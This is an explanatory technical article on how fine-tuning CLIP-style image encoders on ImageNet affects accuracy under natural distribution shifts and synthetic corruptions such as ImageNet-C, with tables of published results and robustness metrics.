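# Fine-tuning CLIP-style image encoders and robustness to corrupted images

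## What are fine-tuning, natural shift and corruption robustness?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI introduced in 2021. Each model pairs an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, with a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Because the two lists can be compared directly, a CLIP model can classify pictures by matching them to written class names, without training on the task at hand. Other models, such as ALIGN and BASIC, work the same way, and a "CLIP-style encoder" is the image encoder of any of these models.

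Fine-tuning means training a CLIP-style model further on labelled images for one particular task. This usually makes the model more accurate on images like those in the new training set, but often makes it less accurate than before on images that differ from them. Robustness is the degree to which accuracy holds up when the test images change. The change can be a natural shift, where the test set contains different pictures such as sketches or new photographs, or a synthetic corruption, where a program degrades existing pictures with noise, blur or compression. Most research on fine-tuning CLIP has used natural shifts, so it is unclear whether its findings hold and its remedies work for corrupted images.

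### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained the image and text encoders together. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes an embedding (the encoder's list of numbers) for every image and every text. It then computes the cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, for all N × N combinations. Training adjusts both encoders' weights to raise the similarity of the N pairs that occurred together and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. A batch of 32,768 pairs gives more than a billion combinations per step, nearly all of them mismatched. The method is called "contrastive" because the training signal is the difference between the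 right caption and the wrong ones. It uses no fixed list of categories. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but found that far less efficient.

The usual test bed is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. To classify them zero-shot, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and runs the text encoder on every caption. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, write the whole procedure as one matrix product:

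$$f(x) = g(x)^\top W_{\text{zero-shot}}, \qquad W_{\text{zero-shot}} = [\,h(s_1), \dots, h(s_k)\,]$$

Here g(x) is the d-dimensional embedding of image x, and h(s_j) is the embedding of the caption for class j. The matrix has d rows and one column for each of the k classes. The product contains one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

The wording of the captions affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous ("crane" in ImageNet can mean the machine or the bird), and few captions in CLIP's training data were bare names. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy by putting the class name into "A photo of a ...", and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples.

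### Linear probe and end-to-end fine-tuning

The zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier whose weights come from text. Someone who has labelled images can replace those weights with trained ones. A linear probe freezes the encoder and fits a new weight matrix W to the labelled data. End-to-end fine-tuning updates the encoder's weights and usually W too. Both methods minimise cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and often add a penalty on large weights. Wortsman and colleagues initialise W with the zero-shot weights rather than at random, so fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model.

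The difference matters for robustness because a linear probe moves only the boundaries between classes and leaves the embedding of a sketch or noisy photograph unchanged. End-to-end fine-tuning changes the embeddings, including those of images unlike anything in the fine-tuning set. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for evaluating CLIP because end-to-end fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide where pretraining failed to produce good ones.

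Wortsman and colleagues call the distribution of the fine-tuning data the reference distribution. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the test set from that distribution, and every measure of robustness involves a comparison with clean accuracy.

### The natural shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, drew the line between the two types of shift. A natural shift relies only on unmodified images. A synthetic one involves changes that somebody made to existing images in order to test robustness. Five natural test sets recur throughout the work on CLIP, all with classes that overlap ImageNet's:

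- ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set. Its makers followed the original collection process closely, as *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) explains, and the ranking of models stayed almost the same. Accuracy nevertheless fell by 11 to 14% across a wide range of architectures, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
- ImageNet-R, which comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* itself, has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes: paintings, sculptures, toys and the like.
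- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketch-like images for the same categories as the ImageNet validation set. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built it while working on networks that depend less on colour and texture and more on overall structure.
- ObjectNet consists of photographs from crowd workers, with controls over background, rotation and viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. The 113 classes it shares with ImageNet hold 18,574 images, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) puts the fall in accuracy from ImageNet at about 40 to 45% for the leading models of the time.
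- ImageNet-A has 7,500 real photographs from 200 classes. The makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, a procedure that *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls adversarial filtering.

These five tests are very different. ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet, while a pencil drawing of a lemon has almost none of the colour and texture of a photographed one. An average over all five can therefore hide a gain on one and a loss on another.

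### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is the standard benchmark for corruption robustness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines its 15 types of corruption, grouped into four families. Noise includes Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise; blur includes defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom; weather includes snow, frost, fog and brightness; and digital includes contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption is applied at five severities, from barely noticeable to destructive, giving 75 altered copies of the ImageNet validation set, or 3.75 million test images.

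Every ImageNet-C image is a corrupted copy of an ImageNet validation photograph, with the same objects, framing and label. Sketch datasets and ObjectNet differ in that their images come from other sources. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet has trained on photographs from the same collection as ImageNet-C's originals, so it could gain accuracy on ImageNet-C for a reason that does not apply to sketches. It could also lose accuracy if fine-tuning makes its features more fragile under noise. The benchmark's design alone does not show which effect is larger.

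Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model by its errors relative to those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They do this because corruptions differ in difficulty: fog usually obscures an object more than a change of brightness does. For a model f and corruption c, with E the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

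The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a model's average corruption error over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. If AlexNet misclassifies 80% of motion-blurred images on average and another model misclassifies 60%, that model's corruption error for motion blur is 75. Because each model's error is divided by AlexNet's, an extra percentage point of error raises the mCE more on corruptions where AlexNet's error was low.

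A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error first and so compares how much corruption raises the model's error with how much it raises AlexNet's. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is far better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0 is slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks. The comparison is slightly unfair to ResNet-50, because AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean images correctly and so has less accuracy to lose.

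Not all papers use these scores. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports plain mean accuracy, without normalizing by AlexNet's results, and averages over 19 corruptions, which matches the original 15 plus the four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for validation. Two results labeled "ImageNet-C" may therefore not be comparable.

### Four ways to measure robustness

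The simplest measure is raw accuracy under shift, the percentage of shifted or corrupted images that the model gets right. This is what ultimately matters to anyone using the model on such images, but it does not separate robustness from general competence. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under shift, compared with 5 for the first.

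That loss, the drop from clean accuracy, is the second measure. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) call it "residual robustness" in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* and remark that industry generally measures robustness this way. They also use the retained share, which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. In Taori's example, it is 94% for the first model and 84% for the second.

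Effective robustness, the fourth measure, needs a baseline. If one takes many models that have trained only on the reference distribution and plots accuracy under shift against clean accuracy, the points often fall close to a smooth curve. Call the curve β. It gives the accuracy under shift that an ordinary model with a given clean accuracy would reach, and effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

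$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f))$$

A logit transformation turns the curve into a straight line by replacing each accuracy p with ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Fitting β then means finding a slope and an intercept.

An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose that for ordinary models the odds of a correct answer under some shift are one third of the odds on clean images. A model with 75% clean accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so the baseline under shift is 1 to 1, or 50%. At 90% clean accuracy the odds are 9 to 1 and the baseline is 3 to 1, or 75%. Now take a zero-shot model and fine-tune it:

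| | Zero-shot model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75% | 90% |
| Raw accuracy under shift | 68% | 76% |
| Drop from clean accuracy | 7 points | 14 points |
| Retained share | 91% | 84% |
| Baseline at that clean accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Effective robustness | +18 points | +1 point |

Fine-tuning raised this model's accuracy on shifted images by 8 points but removed nearly all of its effective robustness. An ordinary classifier with 90% clean accuracy would do almost as well on those images. The fine-tuned model is still the better choice for a user who only wants the most correct answers, but the result should worry a researcher who wants to know whether something useful about the pretrained model was lost.

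The drop and the retained share can both improve just because a model has become more accurate. When an ordinary model moves along the baseline from 75% to 90% clean accuracy, its drop shrinks from 25 points to 15 and its retained share rises from 67% to 83%, but its effective robustness stays at zero.

### Where the baseline is shaky

Effective robustness is only meaningful if the curve it is measured against fits well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to check how often such a curve exists. For ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect (R² of 0.996, where 1 would put every model exactly on the line). On CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted images from the small ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, fog followed a tight line and brightness a somewhat looser one, but Gaussian noise was a clear exception. When models with the same clean accuracy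 differ widely under noise, effective robustness is less meaningful, and it is safer to report raw accuracy together with the drop. ImageNet-A has a different problem, a sharp bend that Taori and colleagues found in its curve at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network used to filter its images.

A further objection, which concerns CLIP directly, is that a model's apparent robustness depends on the dataset used to measure its clean accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when clean accuracy was measured on ImageNet, while the ImageNet models mostly did when it was measured on held-out YFCC images. Each group had lower clean accuracy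 on the dataset it wasn't trained on, so the baseline, the accuracy expected of it under shift, was set too low. Shi and colleagues proposed predicting accuracy under shift from both clean accuracies together, which reduced the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models.

ImageNet is somewhat out of distribution for a zero-shot model, and fine-tuning on ImageNet makes it in-distribution. Some of the fall in effective robustness after fine-tuning may therefore come from how effective robustness is measured. This cannot explain a fall in raw accuracy on sketches.

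### Does robustness to corruptions carry over to natural shifts?

If robustness to corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts, researchers could test models on corrupted images, which are easy to make, instead of new labelled photographs, which are expensive. Taori and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 on 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They compared each model's effective robustness to image corruptions with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the models that were not standard ImageNet classifiers, the correlation was 0.24. Several had large gains on corruptions and little or none on ImageNetV2. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on multiple natural shifts, and it helped unevenly.

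The finding holds on average, with exceptions. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked the natural dataset shifts better than others, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to those shifts. ImageNet-R was a partial exception, where combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that artificially alter the training images, gave 11.2 points of effective robustness.

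Laugros and colleagues found a closer connection a year later. Across 21 models, the correlation between robustness to the existing corruption benchmarks and robustness to the five natural test sets ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark and test set. A selection of corruptions balanced across more categories predicted robustness to some of the natural shifts better. But they measured robustness to natural shifts by the drop in accuracy, which also shrinks when a model becomes more accurate overall. They say that their models had comparable clean accuracies, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so differences in clean accuracy may explain part of the correlation. The 2020 result controls for clean accuracy, so it is the better guide here.

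If success on corruptions correlates only weakly with success on ImageNetV2, then success on natural shifts is also poor evidence of robustness to noise and blur. A fine-tuning method that does well on sketches therefore needs a separate test on ImageNet-C. It is less certain how far this applies to CLIP. Taori and colleagues finished their study before CLIP appeared, and the 21 models that Laugros and colleagues compared did not include it either. Few of the models Taori and colleagues tested had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation.

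## How much natural-shift robustness does fine-tuning on ImageNet cost?

In most published results, fine-tuning a CLIP model end to end on ImageNet raises ImageNet accuracy by about 10 to 13 points and lowers average accuracy on the five natural shifts by 4 to 6 points. Within that average, accuracy rises on ImageNetV2 but falls by 9 to 15 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The average loss depends heavily on the training settings, and one model showed almost no loss in a 2025 baseline.

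### The first evidence

In 2021, Radford and colleagues found that average accuracy under natural shifts fell even when they left the encoder unchanged, so the loss came entirely from the new boundaries between classes. They fitted a linear probe to the features of their best model, ViT-L/14@336px, a large vision transformer that cuts 336-pixel-wide images into square patches 14 pixels wide. In the figures that Wortsman and colleagues reproduce, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the five naturally shifted test sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 and fell by between 1.9 and 4.7 points on each of the other four sets.

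Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked robustness throughout fine-tuning. They mostly used Big Transfer (BiT) networks rather than CLIP models. BiT networks are ResNets pretrained on labelled images, and those in the ImageNet experiments were pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. After every epoch (one pass through the fine-tuning data), they measured accuracy on ImageNet and on a shifted test set, and computed effective robustness from the two.

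Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, then shrank as training converged. It disappeared on ImageNetV2, but the same fine-tuned model kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

Raw accuracy under shift kept rising in these experiments, so the BiT models lost robustness only relative to the baseline. CLIP models often lose raw accuracy too, probably in part because a BiT model normally has to learn an ImageNet classifier during fine-tuning, whereas CLIP starts with a good one and so has more accuracy to lose.

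The decline in effective robustness during fine-tuning does not seem specific to CLIP's captions or contrastive loss. Andreassen and colleagues also tested a BiT model pre-trained on JFT, matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's so that it could classify ImageNet images without training on them. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about the same as zero-shot CLIP's, while a linear probe on CLIP had none. The BiT model's ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than zero-shot CLIP's.

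In the comparison, 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every ordinary model. A BiT model at its peak of effective robustness classified 10% of these images correctly, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Both therefore got some images right that no ordinary model did, which a higher overall score alone would not imply.

Andreassen and colleagues found that making a model forget less of its earlier training did not preserve more of its effective robustness. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but the model retained no more effective robustness than it had without them.

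### The loss on each dataset

Wortsman and colleagues ran both types of fine-tuning on CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, with these results (accuracy in %):

| Test set | Zero-shot model | Linear probe | End-to-end fine-tuning | Change, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
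| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

End-to-end fine-tuning scores one point higher than the linear probe on ImageNet but four points lower on the natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, it scores almost 11 points lower. Excluding ImageNetV2, the average loss from end-to-end fine-tuning is 7.6 points instead of 4.8.

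Even the gain on ImageNetV2 is no sign of preserved robustness. Andreassen and colleagues give the line they fitted to ordinary ImageNet models:

$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{V2}}) = 0.9225 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}) - 0.4896$$

An ordinary model with the zero-shot model's 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet should reach 64.7% on ImageNetV2. The zero-shot model reaches 70.5%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points. The fine-tuned model reaches 86.2% on ImageNet and 76.8% on ImageNetV2, where an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy should reach 76.9%. The linear probe is 0.3 points above the ImageNetV2 accuracy expected from its ImageNet accuracy. Both ways of fine-tuning therefore leave a model about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

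The large fall on ImageNet-A may have a related cause. Its images were filtered to keep ones that an ordinary ImageNet classifier got wrong, so a CLIP model whose errors become more like those of such classifiers should do worse on them. Andreassen and colleagues found some evidence that training on ImageNet makes CLIP's errors more similar in this way. They compared pairs of models by how often the less accurate one is right where the more accurate one is wrong. Zero-shot CLIP differed greatly from the ordinary models by this measure, and training on ImageNet reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

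Smaller CLIP models lose a similar number of points. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, transformers with patches of 16 and 32 pixels. For ViT-B/16, end-to-end fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 80.7% and lowers the five-shift average from 58.4% to 52.8%. For ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy rises from 63.4% to 75.9% and the five-shift average falls from 48.7% to 44.2%. In Wortsman and colleagues' run with ViT-B/16, accuracy on the shifts fell from 58.1% to 53.8%.

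The smaller models can lose a much larger share of their accuracy than the large model. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B/16 drops from 50.1% to 35.2% and ViT-B/32 from 31.4% to 20.0%, a relative loss of around a third for each, compared with about a sixth for the large model.

Fine-tuning does not always reduce accuracy under shift. Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on FMoW, a set of satellite images whose shifted test set differs in time and place. Compared with the zero-shot model, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 28.0% to 73.3% on the reference test set and from 23.8% to 46.0% in the worst region of the shifted one. ImageNet differs because CLIP recognises most of its classes, in both photographs and drawings, before any fine-tuning.

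### Clean accuracy does not reveal the loss

How much robustness is lost depends on settings that barely affect the ImageNet score, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for 10 epochs with learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under natural shift, which is more than the average loss in the results above.

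Choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy can reduce robustness further. When Wortsman and colleagues raised it from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points and accuracy under shift fell by 8. The number of epochs also mattered, and stronger data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) gave similar trends. Someone with only clean validation images would see the gain but not the loss. Picking the robust model therefore requires some shifted test data, or a method that is less sensitive to these settings, such as averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot ones.

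Andreassen and colleagues, in contrast, had found that effective robustness was not sensitive to the learning rate, the loss function or whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. But they worked mostly with BiT models and other ResNets, not CLIP transformers, so Wortsman and colleagues' direct test is the better guide for CLIP.

### What survives fine-tuning

CLIP usually keeps some of its effective robustness after fine-tuning, although the calculation for ImageNetV2 might suggest that it becomes an ordinary classifier. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 16 zero-shot CLIP encoders on ImageNet, covering five architectures and six pretraining datasets, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Effective robustness averaged over the five shifts fell after fine-tuning but remained significant for almost all the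 pretraining datasets.

They reached the same conclusion from the share of ImageNet accuracy that models kept on the shifted sets. Models trained from scratch typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on those sets, while Wortsman and colleagues' large CLIP model kept 96% before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards. This fits Andreassen and colleagues' finding that BiT's effective robustness vanished on ImageNetV2 but not on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet. All of these comparisons measure clean accuracy on ImageNet, so Shi and colleagues' objection applies to them, as Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge.

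Crabbé and colleagues also looked inside the encoder for signs of the loss of robustness. In most of the robust zero-shot models, a few components of the embedding are far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the components after standardizing them to zero mean and unit variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and many of the zero-shot models had far higher values.

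These outliers disappeared after fine-tuning. The models still had what Crabbé and colleagues call privileged directions, directions in the embedding space that carry an unusually large part of the classification, but these were weaker than before. None of the non-robust models had outliers, so finding them is a sign that a model is robust. Their absence is weaker evidence that a model is not robust, because some robust zero-shot models lacked them too. The comparison does not show that the outliers cause robustness.

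### Baselines from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the same experiment. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), for example, fine-tunes ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 end to end on ImageNet and tests them on the same five shifts. The size of the robustness loss is less settled than the older results suggest.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, a different team from the 2024 one despite the shared surnames, report plain fine-tuning as a baseline for their own method. They leave out ObjectNet, so the table below recalculates the older averages on the remaining four shifts (accuracy in %):

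| Model and source | ImageNet after fine-tuning | Four shifts, zero-shot | Four shifts, fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3 | 59.4 | 54.9 | −4.5 |
| ViT-B/16, Kim and colleagues (2024) | 80.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 | −5.8 |
| ViT-B/16, Kim and colleagues (2025) | 81.3 | 59.5 | 59.1 | −0.4 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, Wortsman and colleagues | 86.2 | 74.5 | 70.0 | −4.5 |
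| ViT-L/14, Kim and colleagues (2025) | 84.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | −6.8 |

For ViT-B/16, the 2025 baseline loses almost no accuracy under natural shifts. After fine-tuning, it has exactly the same ImageNet accuracy as Wortsman and colleagues' model but scores 7.8 points higher on ImageNet-A and 5.7 higher on ImageNet-R. Leaving out ObjectNet does not explain the small loss, since the older runs lose 4.5 and 5.8 points on the same four sets. A difference in testing is also an unlikely explanation, because the zero-shot averages agree to within 0.1 points.

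In the earlier experiments, changing the learning rate also produced a gap of several points under shift while clean accuracy stayed equal. Gentler training settings are therefore the most likely explanation for the gap here, although this is inferred from the pattern of results. Newer recipes have not removed the loss in general. The larger model in the same 2025 paper loses 6.8 points, more than Wortsman and colleagues' version did, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A falls from 70.8% to 55.7%. The comparison between the two large models is less exact because they take different input sizes, but settings that are mild for one model may be too aggressive for another.

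*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same small loss for ViT-B/16, but it takes its figures for standard fine-tuning from the 2025 paper, so it adds no new measurement. It also lists that baseline's accuracy on four other datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10), using CLIP's original text classifier on the fine-tuned image encoder. The average falls from 86.7% to 83.1%, so a model can lose little accuracy on the ImageNet shifts and still get worse at other tasks.

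The choice of baseline also affects how much a remedy appears to help. Kim and colleagues' (2025) method reaches 64.4% on the four shifts with ViT-B/16, which is 5.3 points better than their own fine-tuned baseline, but 9.5 points better than Wortsman and colleagues' baseline and 10.7 points better than the 2024 baseline. Its gain over the zero-shot model, whose accuracy hardly varies between papers, is 4.9 points.

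## Does fine-tuning on ImageNet also hurt accuracy on corrupted images?

Fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet appears to raise its accuracy on corrupted images. In four pairs of published models, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 16 to 24 points higher after fine-tuning, while accuracy on ImageNet-R fell in every pair. Most of the gain on corrupted images seems to come from classifying ImageNet photographs better in general. If anything, the models became slightly less robust to corruption relative to their clean accuracy.

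### Accuracy before and after

The figures come from *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper mainly studies a further round of fine-tuning on small datasets, but it also reports the scores of zero-shot and ImageNet-fine-tuned CLIP models before that round. Some of the models were pretrained on OpenAI's data and others on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-text pairs. The ImageNet-C scores are average accuracies, not errors relative to AlexNet's.

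| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | Drop | Retained share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 64.4% | 38.2% | 26.2 | 59% | 0.34 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 85.3% | 62.6% | 22.7 | 73% | 0.29 |
| LAION-2B ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 70.2% | 43.0% | 27.2 | 61% | 0.32 |
| LAION-2B ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 85.5% | 63.0% | 22.5 | 74% | 0.29 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 59.6% | 35.9% | 23.7 | 60% | 0.38 |
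| OpenAI ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 82.0% | 57.9% | 24.1 | 71% | 0.30 |
| LAION-2B ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 66.6% | 41.6% | 25.0 | 62% | 0.36 |
| LAION-2B ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 82.6% | 57.5% | 25.1 | 70% | 0.29 |

Raw accuracy on corrupted images and the share of clean accuracy retained both improve in all four pairs. The drop from clean accuracy shrinks by about 4 points for the two ViT-B/16 models but barely changes for the two ViT-B/32 models.

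The drop and the retained share tend to improve just because clean accuracy is higher, so the table also gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer on corrupted images divided by the odds on clean ones. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the zero-shot odds are 1.81 on clean images and 0.62 on corrupted ones, a ratio of 0.34. After fine-tuning, they are 5.80 and 1.67, a ratio of 0.29. If the ratio had stayed at 0.34, the fine-tuned model would have reached 66.5% on ImageNet-C instead of 62.6%. The same calculation gives shortfalls of 2 to 6 points for the other three pairs.

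This calculation assumes that ordinary models keep roughly the same odds ratio as they become more accurate. The paper's two ResNets fit that assumption well, with ratios of 0.20 for a ResNet-18 with 69.8% clean accuracy and 0.21 for a ResNet-50 with 80.3%. But the paper's supervised ViT-B models have ratios of 0.30 to 0.37, so no single baseline curve fits both architectures. Whether CLIP seems to have effective robustness on ImageNet-C therefore depends on which ordinary models we compare it with. The fairest comparison is with other vision transformers of the same size, and the fine-tuned CLIP models have ratios at or just below the bottom of that range.

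### A low baseline and an unknown recipe

Hwang and colleagues report a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 64.4% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, lower than the 68.3% reported by Kim and colleagues (2024). *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 67.7% using the single caption "a photo of a ...", so the lack of a large set of caption phrasings probably doesn't fully explain the lower figure. If the baseline is too low, fine-tuning will look better than it is.

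A second set of zero-shot results gives an idea of how much this matters. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested the same OpenAI model and reported 68.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.9% on ImageNet-C. Against this baseline, fine-tuning adds 18.7 points on ImageNet-C instead of 24.4. The drop from clean to corrupted accuracy still shrinks, from 24.6 points to 22.7, and the share of clean accuracy retained still rises, from 64% to 73%. The odds ratio falls from 0.36 to 0.29, a larger fall than with the first set of results.

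The choice of baseline matters more for the natural shifts. In Hwang and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gains 2.9 points on ImageNet-A and 0.2 on ObjectNet. Against Wang and colleagues' higher zero-shot results, these gains become losses of 2.1 and 2.8 points. The gain on ImageNet-Sketch shrinks from 6.6 points to 2.4, and the loss on ImageNet-R grows from 7.6 points to 11.9. Only the large gain on ImageNet-C clearly does not depend on the baseline.

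It is also somewhat unclear what the fine-tuning involved, because the fine-tuned models are public checkpoints from timm, a library of pretrained image models. Hwang and colleagues did not control how they were trained. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 reaches 85.3% on ImageNet in this version, compared with 80.7 to 81.3% in the fine-tuning experiments on natural shifts, which suggests a more elaborate recipe. If that recipe altered the training images in ways that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, some of the gain would come from those alterations rather than from fine-tuning itself. The recipes are worth checking before using these checkpoints as evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

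Two supervised models in the same paper suggest how large such an effect could be. Both are ViT-B/16 transformers trained first on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million labelled images, and then on ImageNet. One of them also used AugReg, a standard package of data augmentation and regularization for vision transformers. The model with AugReg scores 66.5% on ImageNet-C, 8.2 points above the other's 58.3%. Hwang and colleagues note that AugReg includes some of ImageNet-C's own corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast.

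Part of that difference reflects the AugReg model's higher accuracy on clean images (84.5% against 81.8%) rather than greater robustness. If it had the other model's odds ratio, it would score about 63% on ImageNet-C, so clean accuracy leaves between 3 and 4 points unexplained. An effect of this size would explain only a small part of the 19 to 24 points that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 gained. A recipe with image alterations that are stronger or more similar to the corruptions could have a larger effect.

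### Why ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R move in opposite directions

The origin of the test images seems to matter more than how unusual they look. Hwang and colleagues tested two other sets that help to separate the two explanations. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing are copies of the ImageNet validation photographs that a program has converted into cartoons and drawings. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning for the two ViT-B/16 models (in %):

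| Test set | Origin of the images | OpenAI | Change | LAION-2B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Cartoon | Edited ImageNet photographs | 48.2 → 76.3 | +28.1 | 59.2 → 78.2 | +19.0 |
| ImageNet-C | Edited ImageNet photographs | 38.2 → 62.6 | +24.4 | 43.0 → 63.0 | +20.0 |
| ImageNet-Drawing | Edited ImageNet photographs | 33.3 → 55.7 | +22.4 | 37.5 → 58.4 | +20.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 57.8 → 75.7 | +17.9 | 62.3 → 75.6 | +13.3 |
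| ImageNet-Sketch | Other sources | 44.3 → 50.9 | +6.6 | 56.1 → 55.4 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-A | Other sources | 44.4 → 47.3 | +2.9 | 38.0 → 41.5 | +3.5 |
| ObjectNet | Other sources | 50.5 → 50.7 | +0.2 | 50.8 → 51.1 | +0.3 |
| ImageNet-R | Other sources | 73.5 → 65.9 | −7.6 | 80.6 → 68.8 | −11.8 |

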